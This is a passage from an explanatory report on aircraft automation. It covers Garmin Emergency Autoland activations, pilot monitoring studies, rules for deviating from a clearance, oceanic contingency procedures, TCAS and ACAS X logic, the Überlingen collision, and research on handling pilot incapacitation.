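4. It broadcasts the words "pilot incapacitation" with its position, runway and expected landing time, and repeats the message during the flight.
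5. It flies a satellite-guided approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway. On some aircraft it also shuts down the engines.

*Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, explains that the system considers runway size, wind, weather, terrain and fuel when it chooses an airport. It prefers airports with a control tower and is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too bad, the system picks another. Older software can choose an airport with a closed runway because it doesn't read the notices that announce closures.

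Anyone who can reach the autopilot disconnect button can cancel Autoland at any point, but a pilot otherwise has very little influence over it. The system cannot follow a controller's instructions, and it won't abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. It also has no link to the collision avoidance system and does not react to other aircraft, according to the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority. IFATCA writes that Autoland can comply with resolution advisories, but it cites a magazine article, and the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority are better sources.

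These would be serious defects in a system for everyday use. Garmin argued that once the only pilot is unconscious, the flight will probably end in a crash anyway. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that this reasoning allowed the company to certify Autoland to lower reliability standards than an airliner's automatic landing system. In the formula, *L* is so large that a fairly high chance of a wrong action is acceptable, provided the pilot really is unable to fly.

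### Two activations over Austin

On 14 September 2024, an object struck the windscreen of a Cirrus SF50, a small single-engine jet, approaching Austin, Texas. The pilot was alone and unhurt, but Autoland began to activate. *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, uses data from the aircraft's maintenance computer to reconstruct what happened.

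The aircraft was about 1,540 feet above the ground at 167 knots. A warning appeared for 10 seconds, then Autoland took control for about 10 seconds before the pilot evidently switched it off. Four or five seconds later the warning came back for another 10 seconds, and Autoland took control again for 9 seconds before it was switched off for good. The pilot then landed normally.

The pilot thought the impact had set off the system. The activation button is in the overhead console, about 2 feet behind the top of the windscreen, so the impact may have jolted it, but the preliminary report gives no cause. The episode lasted about 44 seconds, in daylight with 10 miles of visibility, and the jet would have flown 2 nautical miles in that time. An unwanted turn at that height could have been much more dangerous in cloud with a less alert pilot.

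The override worked both times, but the veto didn't, because each 10-second warning ran out before the pilot cancelled. After something hits the windscreen, a pilot may need those seconds to work out whether the aircraft is still flying properly. The warning's quick return also suggests that a cancellation should do more than stop the current sequence. For example, the system could then require stronger evidence of incapacitation before it takes control again.

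### From Aspen to Denver, 20 December 2025

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency 15 months later. The aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200 twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, had been fitted with the system in February 2025. Buffalo River Aviation, which managed it, was moving it from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers.

The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. According to the operator, the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and began announcing that the pilot was incapacitated.

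Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the airport, heard these announcements on the emergency frequency. According to his account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask then reported the loss of pressure. After a couple of calls, Barstad heard no more from him. The tower controller, who could not reach the crew, told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. One automated message gave the aircraft's position as 2 miles from the airport, with 19 minutes until landing. The King Air flew a wide circle to the south-east while the controller cleared the way, then landed and stopped on the runway at about 2:20 p.m. with no one hurt.

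Early reports relied on the announcement and described the pilots as incapacitated. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, corrected this, saying the crew had chosen to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin systems. He said the pilots were using their emergency authority and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

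Leaving Autoland engaged was sensible because a pilot who feels well after a decompression may still be short of oxygen, and a mask may be leaking. It protected the crew in case they passed out later, and it let them monitor the flight instead of flying by hand in difficult weather.

However, Garmin and the FAA had planned for Autoland to be used only in "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", the limit stated in the King Air's approved manual. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it too. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies as well, which appears to conflict with the manual. Garmin's reason for accepting lower reliability also no longer clearly applied, because the alternative to Autoland on this flight was two capable, trained pilots with oxygen, who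 presumably had a good chance of landing safely.

The crew also had less control over the system than they might have wanted. Another pilot recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Cancelling Autoland would have freed the radios, but it would also have ended the automatic flying. The King Air manual does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing, which a pilot supervising it would need to know. Garmin designed the controls partly to keep frightened passengers from interfering. Straub said the company was learning from the event.

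Some critics think the pilots should have taken over. A reader commenting on Ryan's article *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argues that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, then took another six to reach 10,000 feet. People without supplemental oxygen would have spent those ten minutes in air at about half its sea-level pressure. The commenter would have turned west, where lower ground allowed a faster descent. This is one person's reading of the flight track, but if it is right, it raises a question about the choice of airport as well as the crew's decision not to take over.

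The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published a finding by mid-October 2026, so the account of what the pilots knew and intended still comes from their employer.

The flight is good evidence that Autoland can find an airport and land at it. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, calls it the only recorded real-world activation, which must mean the only complete one, given what happened over Austin. IFATCA goes too far when it cites the flight to support the claim that such systems have already saved lives in several instances, because nobody can know whether these pilots would have landed safely without Autoland.

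Autoland treated the crew as incapacitated because they did not cancel it, but they had agreed to let it continue. A button for "crew conscious, continue" would have let the system broadcast an accurate message and given the pilots back their radios without ending the automatic flight.

### How well pilots monitor and take over

A veto or an override protects a flight only if the pilot notices what the system is doing, and simulator experiments give reason to doubt that pilots always will. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simplified flight task while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability was constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. People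 watched the gauges well when that was their only task, so the problem came from having other things to do, as pilots in cruise usually have.

Airline pilots also miss changes in the automation. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots closely watched speed, altitude and heading, but looked much less at the displays that show what the automation is set to do. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Even when they looked at the new mode, they sometimes did not work out what it would make the aircraft do.

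To take over, a pilot must also know where the aircraft is and what should happen next. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and deciding on the next navigation step. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse. A pilot who cancels a bad detour needs these navigation skills because the aircraft will be off its old route and may be near a storm.

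An automatic mode can contribute to an accident if the pilot doesn't recognise that it is on. The Cirrus SF50 has an autopilot mode for use with its whole-aircraft parachute. In November 2022, corroded electrical parts probably switched this mode on in one aircraft during flight. According to the investigators' text, reproduced in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, the pilot probably didn't recognise this, although the autopilot display showed the mode. He believed that the aircraft was beyond recovery and released the parachute. The FAA later ordered owners to disable the mode. In Boeing's MCAS accidents, too, the crews could in principle have stopped the automatic action, but they were not able to identify it in time.

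These experiments did not measure how long pilots take to reverse a route change that a system has started. Designers often assume short reaction times for well-practised responses. In collision avoidance systems, for example, they assume that a pilot will begin to follow a resolution advisory within 5 seconds. The Austin pilot took about 20 seconds from the first warning to switch Autoland off, and 19 seconds the second time. One pilot is far too small a sample to set a standard, but these times suggest that 10 seconds is too short for a pilot to veto a change they did not expect.

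For the example flight, consent is the better rule, with a separate procedure for when the pilots don't answer. The system could show the detour as soon as it finds it. If the pilots haven't answered after 60 seconds, it could ask whether they are able to respond. If they say they are, the aircraft stays on its route and the alert continues. If they don't answer within another 30 seconds, the system could treat them as incapacitated and still have about 2 minutes to tell the controller and start the turn. Testers would need to check those times with pilots who were not expecting the alert.

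### One pilot or two in cruise

Manufacturers' plans for smaller crews make it more urgent to decide what the aircraft should do when a pilot does not respond. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. Under extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would share the flight, and one would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

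EASA commissioned a study of both ideas and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Because this conclusion rests on a lack of evidence, a better cockpit could change it. The risks examined included undetected incapacitation, a lone pilot becoming drowsy, a resting pilot having just woken up, toilet breaks, and the loss of a colleague who catches mistakes.

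Pilots' unions, including ALPA and the European Cockpit Association, want to keep the second pilot because two people can check each other's work and divide it in an emergency, with one flying while the other runs checklists and talks to the controller. An experiment by NASA and the FAA supports them on workload. Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, put 36 airline pilots through system failures in a Boeing 737 simulator. Flying alone raised their workload considerably, and they judged it less safe. The unions also have jobs to protect, but that doesn't weaken the simulator results.

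Airbus and other supporters reply that the comparison should be with a better-equipped aircraft, not with today's cockpit minus a pilot. New systems could monitor the lone pilot's alertness, handle more of the routine work and land the aircraft if necessary. A pilot who slept properly during the cruise might also be fresher for the landing. Supporters point out that accident rates kept falling after automation replaced the flight engineers that airliners once needed.

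Airbus is coordinating SOLO, a European research project on what should happen if a lone pilot becomes incapacitated. Under its approach, the aircraft would fly itself to a suitable airport, supervised by controllers and an airline team on the ground. IFATCA, which sits on the project's advisory board, reports that controllers in one set of trials did not support single-pilot operations without that ground team, but worried that communication with the team might be slow and prone to error. IFATCA considers the simulations unrealistically perfect and says real workloads would be higher.

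Automatic descent and landing address only part of the unions' case, because they can help after a pilot has passed out but don't catch the mistake when a conscious pilot accepts a bad detour. In the example flight, a lone pilot would have three and a half minutes to check the route and fuel and get the controller's agreement. The resting pilot would need some of that time to wake up and understand the problem. A rerouting system for such a flight would have to detect the storm earlier, or be shown to make proposals reliable enough to need only one person's check.

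## Changing an air traffic control clearance

Even if the crew of the example flight accepts the detour south of the storm, the aircraft isn't allowed to turn yet, because its clearance covers only the original route. The crew needs a new clearance within three and a half minutes, or a legal reason to turn without one.

### Three reasons to leave a clearance

The US federal regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (eCFR) allows a pilot in command to deviate from an air traffic control clearance in three cases: when the pilot obtains an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system (TCAS). A pilot who deviates in an emergency or to follow an advisory must notify air traffic control as soon as possible.

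The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) allowed pilots to deviate from a clearance to follow a resolution advisory, even without an emergency. It turned into law a policy that had applied while airlines were introducing TCAS. The exception covers only resolution advisories, so a rerouting system that predicts a conflict four minutes ahead and turns to avoid it needs an amended clearance, as it would for any other route change.

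The *Rules of the Air* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flying standards, contain similar provisions and apply without exception over the high seas. An aircraft must keep to its current flight plan unless it obtains clearance for a change or an emergency "necessitates immediate action by the aircraft". Under a separate provision, the pilot remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including by following a resolution advisory.

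The US rule is addressed to the pilot in command and the ICAO rule to the aircraft. The ICAO wording probably still doesn't let a machine take the pilot's place. The same rules refer to "an aircraft that is aware that another is compelled to land", so "aircraft" is evidently shorthand for the people flying it.

Automation can do much of the work of changing or departing from a clearance even when a healthy crew is on board. ICAO makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so the pilot is still responsible for a turn flown by the autopilot. A computer can also recognise a resolution advisory, or check that a new clearance matches the route it is about to fly. Responding to an emergency is harder to automate because somebody has to judge that one exists. ICAO lets the pilot in command depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests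 of safety". A sensor can detect low cabin pressure, but it cannot determine whether departing from the rules is necessary.

If both pilots are unconscious, there is an emergency, but the person with authority to respond can't do so, and neither rule names a substitute. A designer can argue that the emergency exception covers the aircraft's automatic response, and a regulator that certifies such a system has in practice accepted that argument. It would be safer for the rules to state which automatic systems may deviate from a clearance and who must approve them.

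### Asking for the detour

While the crew waits for an answer, the aircraft gets closer to the storm and needs a sharper turn to stay 20 miles away:

| Time before the turn | Distance to the storm | Smallest turn that keeps 20 miles clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 80 miles | 20 degrees |
| 90 seconds | 69 miles | 23 degrees |
| 130 seconds | 64 miles | 25 degrees |
| 208 seconds | 54 miles | 30 degrees, the specification's limit |
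| 240 seconds | 50 miles | 32 degrees |

Voice is usually the better way to request the change. If the crew takes 45 seconds to check the proposal and the controller takes another 45 to look at the traffic and answer, the aircraft can turn 90 seconds after the system found the detour. Because of this delay, the crew should ask for 30 degrees right of course, although 20 would have been enough at the start.

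The controller may approve less than the crew asked for. Weather approvals often have a limit, such as "twenty degrees right", and let the pilot manoeuvre anywhere within it. If the example aircraft received that approval after 90 seconds, it would pass about 16 miles from the storm instead of 20. The rerouting system must therefore check the route the controller approved. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* tells pilots to request an amendment if they consider a clearance unsafe, and the system could prompt the crew to do so before the turn begins.

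A data link request takes longer than a voice request but avoids mishearing. If the exchange takes 130 seconds, the shortest of the times in the FAA's guidelines, and the crew has already spent 45 seconds on the proposal, they have only about half a minute left to load the route and turn. The crew could get approval by voice to turn, then receive the full route by data link so that the flight management system has the point where the aircraft should rejoin its route.

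If the system has two changes to request by data link, it should send the preferred one first and keep the other in reserve. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2016, last amended in November 2024) tells controllers to answer UNABLE to a whole message if they can grant only part of it. They may then approve the acceptable part in a separate message. If the system asks for a turn south and a climb to flight level 370 together, traffic that blocks the climb could delay approval of the turn.

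#### If the controller refuses

Suppose the controller answers after 90 seconds that traffic to the south makes the turn impossible. The crew can ask for a smaller turn, a heading chosen by the controller, or the climb, which they can still start at any time in the next four and a half minutes. The system can help by showing how much storm margin each option would leave. It should also record the refusal as a constraint on using that airspace. Otherwise it may request the same detour again a minute later.

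If the controller also refuses the climb, the aircraft must stay on its route unless the crew has an emergency. It would cross the storm 3,000 feet above the tops, 2,000 feet less than the designers wanted. A crew that sees the storm growing towards the aircraft may reasonably declare an emergency and turn anyway. The software should not be able to do the same merely because the route breaches its own margin, since it could then overrule every refusal by declaring an emergency.

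#### If nobody answers

A controller may not reply because they are busy, the frequency is blocked or a radio has failed. ICAO requires the data link system to alert the pilot or controller when an expected reply does not arrive. The crew can then call by voice, try another frequency or the emergency frequency (121.5 MHz), or ask the dispatcher to contact the control centre.

ICAO's *NAT Doc 007* (2026) warns pilots of light aircraft that over the North Atlantic they usually talk to a radio operator who relays messages to the controller, and that requests for a new route or level may take some time. Solar activity can also disrupt long-range radio for a few minutes to several hours.

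If the radio really has failed, the controller can predict what the aircraft will do. In cloud, under ICAO's radio failure procedure, an aircraft in radar airspace keeps its last assigned speed and level for seven minutes, then returns to those in its filed flight plan. Where controllers have no radar, it keeps them for 20 minutes. Controllers separate other traffic on the assumption that the aircraft will follow this procedure, so an unannounced turn round the storm would take the example aircraft where they don't expect it.

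A rerouting system should never treat the end of a waiting period as approval. After three and a half minutes without an answer, the pilot in command decides whether to continue, wait for the climb or turn under emergency authority. If the crew turns, the system can set the transponder to 7700 and broadcast the aircraft's position and intentions.

### The oceanic weather procedure

Over an ocean, where a controller may be slow to reply, pilots have a more exact procedure for storms. It comes close to being an algorithm. If a pilot must deviate and can't get a clearance in time, ICAO sets out these actions:

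1. If possible, turn away from any organised system of tracks.
2. Broadcast the aircraft's identity, level, position and intentions, turn on the exterior lights and watch for other traffic.
3. Stay at the assigned level while less than 5 nautical miles from the cleared track.
4. At 5 miles, if going farther, change level by 300 feet. Eastbound aircraft descend if they have turned left and climb if they have turned right. Westbound aircraft do the reverse.
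5. Keep trying to get a clearance.
6. On the way back, return to the assigned level by the time the aircraft is within 5 miles of the track.

If the example flight were over the Atlantic, it would leave its track on a heading 21 degrees to the right. After flying 14 miles in a little under two minutes, it would be 5 miles off track and would climb from 35,000 to 35,300 feet. It would stay there for about 19 minutes before descending to rejoin its route.

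On east-west tracks, every aircraft that deviates north descends, and every aircraft that deviates south climbs. If two aircraft at the same level on parallel tracks turn towards each other, they therefore end up 600 feet apart vertically. That is less than the normal 1,000 feet but much better than no vertical separation.

The procedure can reduce the vertical separation between two aircraft. Suppose the northern aircraft is at 35,000 feet and the southern one at 36,000. If they turn towards each other, the first climbs to 35,300 feet and the second descends to 35,700, which reduces their separation from 1,000 feet to 400. This is why the procedure also has pilots broadcast, look out, monitor their collision avoidance system and adjust their path if they find a conflict. A machine that followed only the distances and levels would leave out these steps for avoiding other aircraft.

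Some of the remaining instructions contain vague phrases, such as "if possible" and "at suitable intervals", that must be defined before a programmer can implement them. Others need an agreed source of data. For example, the system can measure the aircraft's distance from the track, but it needs data on whether a nearby track is active that day.

The US version also differs from ICAO's in one detail, the timing of the level change when a controller refuses a wider deviation. Suppose a controller has approved a deviation of 20 miles and the pilot, 12 miles off track, asks for 30 and is refused. Under ICAO's procedure, a pilot who decides to go beyond 20 miles anyway changes level before passing that limit. The FAA's *Special Procedures for In-Flight Contingencies in Oceanic Airspace* tells the pilot to change level "immediately". The ICAO version seems more sensible, because an aircraft within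 its approved 20 miles is still cleared at its present level. OPSGROUP's *Spot The Difference* (2021) explains that countries may adopt different procedures if they publish them, so software would have to determine which version applied at the aircraft's position.

Software that flies contingency procedures would also need updates when those procedures change. Before 2019, a crew with a problem such as an engine failure turned at least 45 degrees and flew parallel to the track, 15 miles from it. According to OPSGROUP's *New NAT contingency procedures for 2019*, the turn became at least 30 degrees and the offset 5 miles, which allowed controllers to space aircraft more closely. The trial began over the North Atlantic on 28 March 2019, according to ICAO's *Special Procedures For In-Flight Contingencies in Oceanic Airspace* (2019). *One Contingency Procedure to rule them all* (Shieff, 2020)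 gives 5 November 2020 as the date for other oceans. An aircraft whose software still used the 15-mile offset could fly into a neighbouring track.

Pilots have fairly often used their own authority in such cases. An FAA paper reports 144 contingency events a year over the North Atlantic between 2006 and 2009. Pilots began about 35 of these a year without waiting for a clearance. The figures cover all kinds of contingency, so they don't show how often weather was the reason.

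### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

In the last minute before a possible collision, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) takes over from both the clearance and the rerouting system. TCAS interrogates nearby transponders about once a second and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. At the example flight's altitude, it warns the crew when that time falls to about 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds if the predicted vertical gap is too small.

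To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS calculates how much vertical separation each would produce, assuming that the pilot reacts in 5 seconds and accelerates gently to 1,500 feet a minute. It chooses the direction in which the aircraft do not cross each other's altitude, if that gives enough separation, and then selects the mildest advisory that does so. At this altitude it aims for at least 600 feet.

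If two level aircraft are on a collision course, one pilot who follows an advisory to climb can prevent the collision as long as the other aircraft stays level. After the 5-second delay, the climbing aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and climbs at that rate for another 27 seconds, gaining roughly 700 feet in total. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to react, the gain falls to about 460 feet.

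When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. This works only if neither pilot does the opposite of their instruction.

The FAA sponsored a successor, ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed. It issues the same kinds of advisory but chooses them differently. Designers assign a very high cost to a collision and lower costs to alerts, reversals and abrupt manoeuvres. A computer then works out in advance, for a very large number of possible encounters, the expected cost of each advisory if the system makes the best available choice in every later second. In flight, the system looks up those costs and weights them by how likely each set of positions and speeds is:

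expected cost of advisory *a* = sum over states *s* of *P*(*s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability that the aircraft are in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the cost from the table. The system chooses the option with the lowest total, which may be to issue no advisory.

As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 5. If the chance of a collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 20 for no alert and 6 for the climb, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert is only 0.3%, the expected penalty for no alert is 3, which is less than the 5 for an alert, so the system waits. This is how ACAS X can avoid some needless alerts that fixed time thresholds would produce. The table of penalties is large, so researchers tried replacing it with a neural network.

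ACAS X still depends on the penalties its designers choose and on their model of how aircraft and pilots behave. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, it led to a lower collision risk and fewer alerts than TCAS. The version for airliners coordinates with aircraft that carry TCAS, which matters because both systems will be in use for many years.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The worst failure of this arrangement was a collision on a clear night near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, many of them children. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Before the collision, both were at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks.

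A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested. He was working at two consoles and trying to arrange a delayed Airbus's approach to another airport. Technicians had taken down part of the radar system for maintenance, so his screen could not display the usual conflict warning. The main telephone lines were also out of service, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

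The German investigators' report gives the sequence to the second:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
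| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and he also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the Boeing in the wrong direction. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

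The investigators blamed the controller's late and mistaken instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against its TCAS advisory. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as a backup, so the crew had some basis for giving priority to the controller.

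Seventeen months earlier, in January 2001, a Japanese controller had mistakenly told a Boeing 747 to descend while its crew had a TCAS advisory to climb. The captain continued down towards a DC-10 that was following its own advisory to descend. The aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and about 100 people were hurt when the 747 manoeuvred violently.

In 2003, ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre.

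Engineers also updated TCAS. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but it often failed to when both were descending at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 corrected this, so in a similar encounter today, TCAS could issue the Boeing's crew a climb advisory if the Tupolev kept descending.

The rule that a TCAS resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's clearance works because TCAS has one simple task, acts for less than a minute and coordinates with the other aircraft. A rerouting system has none of those advantages, so it should rank below the controller. When a resolution advisory begins, the rerouting system should stop any manoeuvre it has started and wait until the aircraft is clear of the conflict. It should then work out a new route from the aircraft's current position, because its earlier proposal may no longer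 be safe.

### Why some autopilots fly the advisory

Pilots don't always follow a clear rule. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) uses radar data from around Boston to examine pilots' responses to advisories to climb. Only 13% of the responses were as quick and strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and 24% were in the opposite direction.

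Many of the last group may have seen the other aircraft and decided, some perhaps correctly, that the advisory was unnecessary. But a pilot can easily look at the wrong aircraft, especially at night, and cannot see what advisory the other crew has received. The data are old and come from one busy area with many small aircraft, so they are not a good estimate of how airline crews behave in cruise today.

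Pilots can also overreact to an advisory. A crew that climbs 1,500 feet when 500 would have been enough may cause a conflict with an aircraft above. Some pilots responded to the TCAS instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster when they were supposed to reduce their vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced those words with "level off, level off".

Airbus addressed these problems by connecting TCAS to the autopilot, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory begins, it flies the manoeuvre at the required rate. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot to fly by hand. In the 15-second example above, an autopilot that reacted within 5 seconds would recover about 250 feet of vertical distance.

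If the advisory is wrong, for example because another aircraft's transponder reports a false altitude, an automatic response leaves the pilot only seconds to notice. Still, the case for automation is much stronger here than for the storm detour, because time is very short, the manoeuvre is brief, and the law already permits it. The pilot is also unlikely to have better information than the two coordinating systems.

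### When the crew does not respond

If neither pilot on the example flight responds to the detour or to the check that follows, the system treats both pilots as incapacitated after 90 seconds. The controller can see the aircraft on radar but must guess what it will do next.

ICAO has no standard message for announcing that an automatic system has taken control, as IFATCA pointed out in a paper for the April 2026 meeting of controllers' associations in Bucharest. Manufacturers can therefore choose their own words and manoeuvres. In Europe, a pilot should turn away from the route before an emergency descent, while over the North Atlantic the pilot should descend midway between two tracks. The Dassault system turns 90 degrees left and the A350 offsets 3 miles to the right, and neither procedure matches both manoeuvres.

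IFATCA's paper proposed that automatic emergency systems follow the same ICAO procedures as aircraft with pilots, and that controllers be trained on these systems. This is a good principle, but the procedures don't always specify what a designer should build. ICAO's first listed action for a pilot in an emergency descent is to "navigate as deemed appropriate by the pilot". Somebody would have to replace that judgement with a definite path, and controllers would have to know that path.

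#### SOLO and RESPONSE

Two European research projects are trying to define that path. SOLO, led by Airbus, considers only lone pilots. RESPONSE also covers partial incapacitation and cases in which two pilots are both unable to fly. Air traffic control organisations from Germany, France, Spain and Britain are partners in SOLO, and simulations took place in Germany and Spain in late 2025.

In those simulations, the aircraft first flew a predictable segment, which gave controllers time to prepare. This segment lasted seven minutes if the emergency began in cruise, or three if the aircraft had already entered the busy airspace around its landing airport. Controllers already know the seven-minute figure because an aircraft with a failed radio holds its level for that long in radar airspace.

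However, a fixed segment could be dangerous in bad weather. If the example aircraft began one along its existing route after 90 seconds, it would fly another 52 miles and finish about 16 miles from the storm. By then it would be too late to make the planned detour or to finish the climb before coming within 20 miles of the storm. A better rule might let the system turn earlier to avoid a hazard, provided it first announced the new track and the time of the turn.

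Controllers' representatives on SOLO's advisory board wanted the aircraft to take whichever route got it on the ground sooner, because a longer flight would disrupt more traffic. The project's members also agreed that the flight should count as an emergency because the aircraft had lost its human backup, even though it could fly itself.

The participants differed over when to stop other traffic using the runway. In the German simulations, it was closed when the emergency aircraft was 25 nautical miles from landing, while the Spanish team suggested closing it at 50. If the aircraft averages 200 knots, it would cover those distances in 7.5 and 15 minutes. At an airport that lands an aircraft every 90 seconds, the longer closure would delay about ten arrivals instead of five. But a late closure leaves little time to clear the runway, and the emergency aircraft may be unable to detect an obstacle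 and abandon its landing.

Communication is another weak point. The aircraft waits for a gap on the controller's frequency before it transmits, then switches to the emergency frequency after its first messages. In many places controllers don't monitor that frequency, and some can't. SOLO's managers told the board that they had not considered a way for the aircraft to repeat a message on request, because it would broadcast the information several times anyway. That may be adequate for a position report, but it is less useful to a controller who has missed one word of the destination and needs it immediately. With the suggested transponder code just for pilot incapacitation, every controller with radar would at least know why the aircraft was behaving oddly.

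The automated messages helped controllers in the simulations reach a shared understanding of the emergency. IFATCA cautions that controllers might do less well if the emergency came as a surprise, which a realistic trial would need to test.

#### Who separates the traffic?

The advisory board has not settled who is responsible for separation while the aircraft chooses its own path. IFATCA argues that the aircraft has taken over decisions about its trajectory and the responsibility for them. Controllers should then keep other traffic away without expecting the aircraft to obey instructions. Participants in RESPONSE's discussions found it hard to assign responsibility for an aircraft that was not following its clearance if the controller had responded reasonably.

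This division of responsibility works if the controller has time to move other aircraft out of the way, but not if the diverting aircraft turns towards traffic two minutes away and has no function for avoiding it. Making the aircraft formally responsible would not protect the people on either flight. The rule for resolution advisories offers only limited help, because it relieves the controller of responsibility for about a minute, while an emergency diversion can last half an hour.

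A workable rule would have to base each side's responsibility on what it can do. The manufacturer could be responsible for making the aircraft announce its path and keep to it for a stated time. The controller would then be responsible for moving other traffic out of that path, as far as the notice allowed. A manufacturer that wanted its aircraft to turn without notice would have to equip it to detect and avoid other aircraft.

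### Aircraft that separate themselves

NASA has proposed going much further by letting suitably equipped aircraft separate themselves from other traffic in normal flight. In *Autonomous Flight Rules* (2011), Wing and Cotton describe airliners that would choose and change their own routes without a clearance. In exchange, their operators would be responsible for keeping them apart from all other traffic, and the airliners would give way to aircraft still under a controller's direction.

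This would solve some of the example flight's problems, because the aircraft could turn round the storm as soon as its crew accepted the detour, with no refusal or radio delay. NASA also expects that controllers could not handle very dense traffic with today's methods. Karr and colleagues describe a proposed network of electric air taxis, with hundreds in flight over one city. Fleet operators would plan the flights and separate them largely independently of air traffic control, using automation reliable enough that no human had to monitor it for failures.

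NASA's prototype planner from the Connecticut flights uses right-of-way rules to decide which aircraft should give way, and usually only one needs to. Researchers used earlier versions to study self-separation for airliners in cruise and for mixed traffic in which some aircraft remained under air traffic control.

The right-of-way rules for pilots would not always be enough to decide which aircraft has priority. When two aircraft converge at about the same level, ICAO requires the aircraft that has the other on its right to give way. If three aircraft approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart, each has another on its right, so all three must give way. Software could choose between them with a further rule, such as an agreed order of identification numbers, but every manufacturer would have to use the same rule.

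Aircraft would also need to exchange their plans. In NASA's earlier simulations, they broadcast planned course changes in a particular message format. Karr and colleagues know of no equipment that supports that format, and they used a different one for their air taxi work. Without such messages, an aircraft can only project another's path from its current motion, and might turn towards an aircraft that was about to turn towards it.

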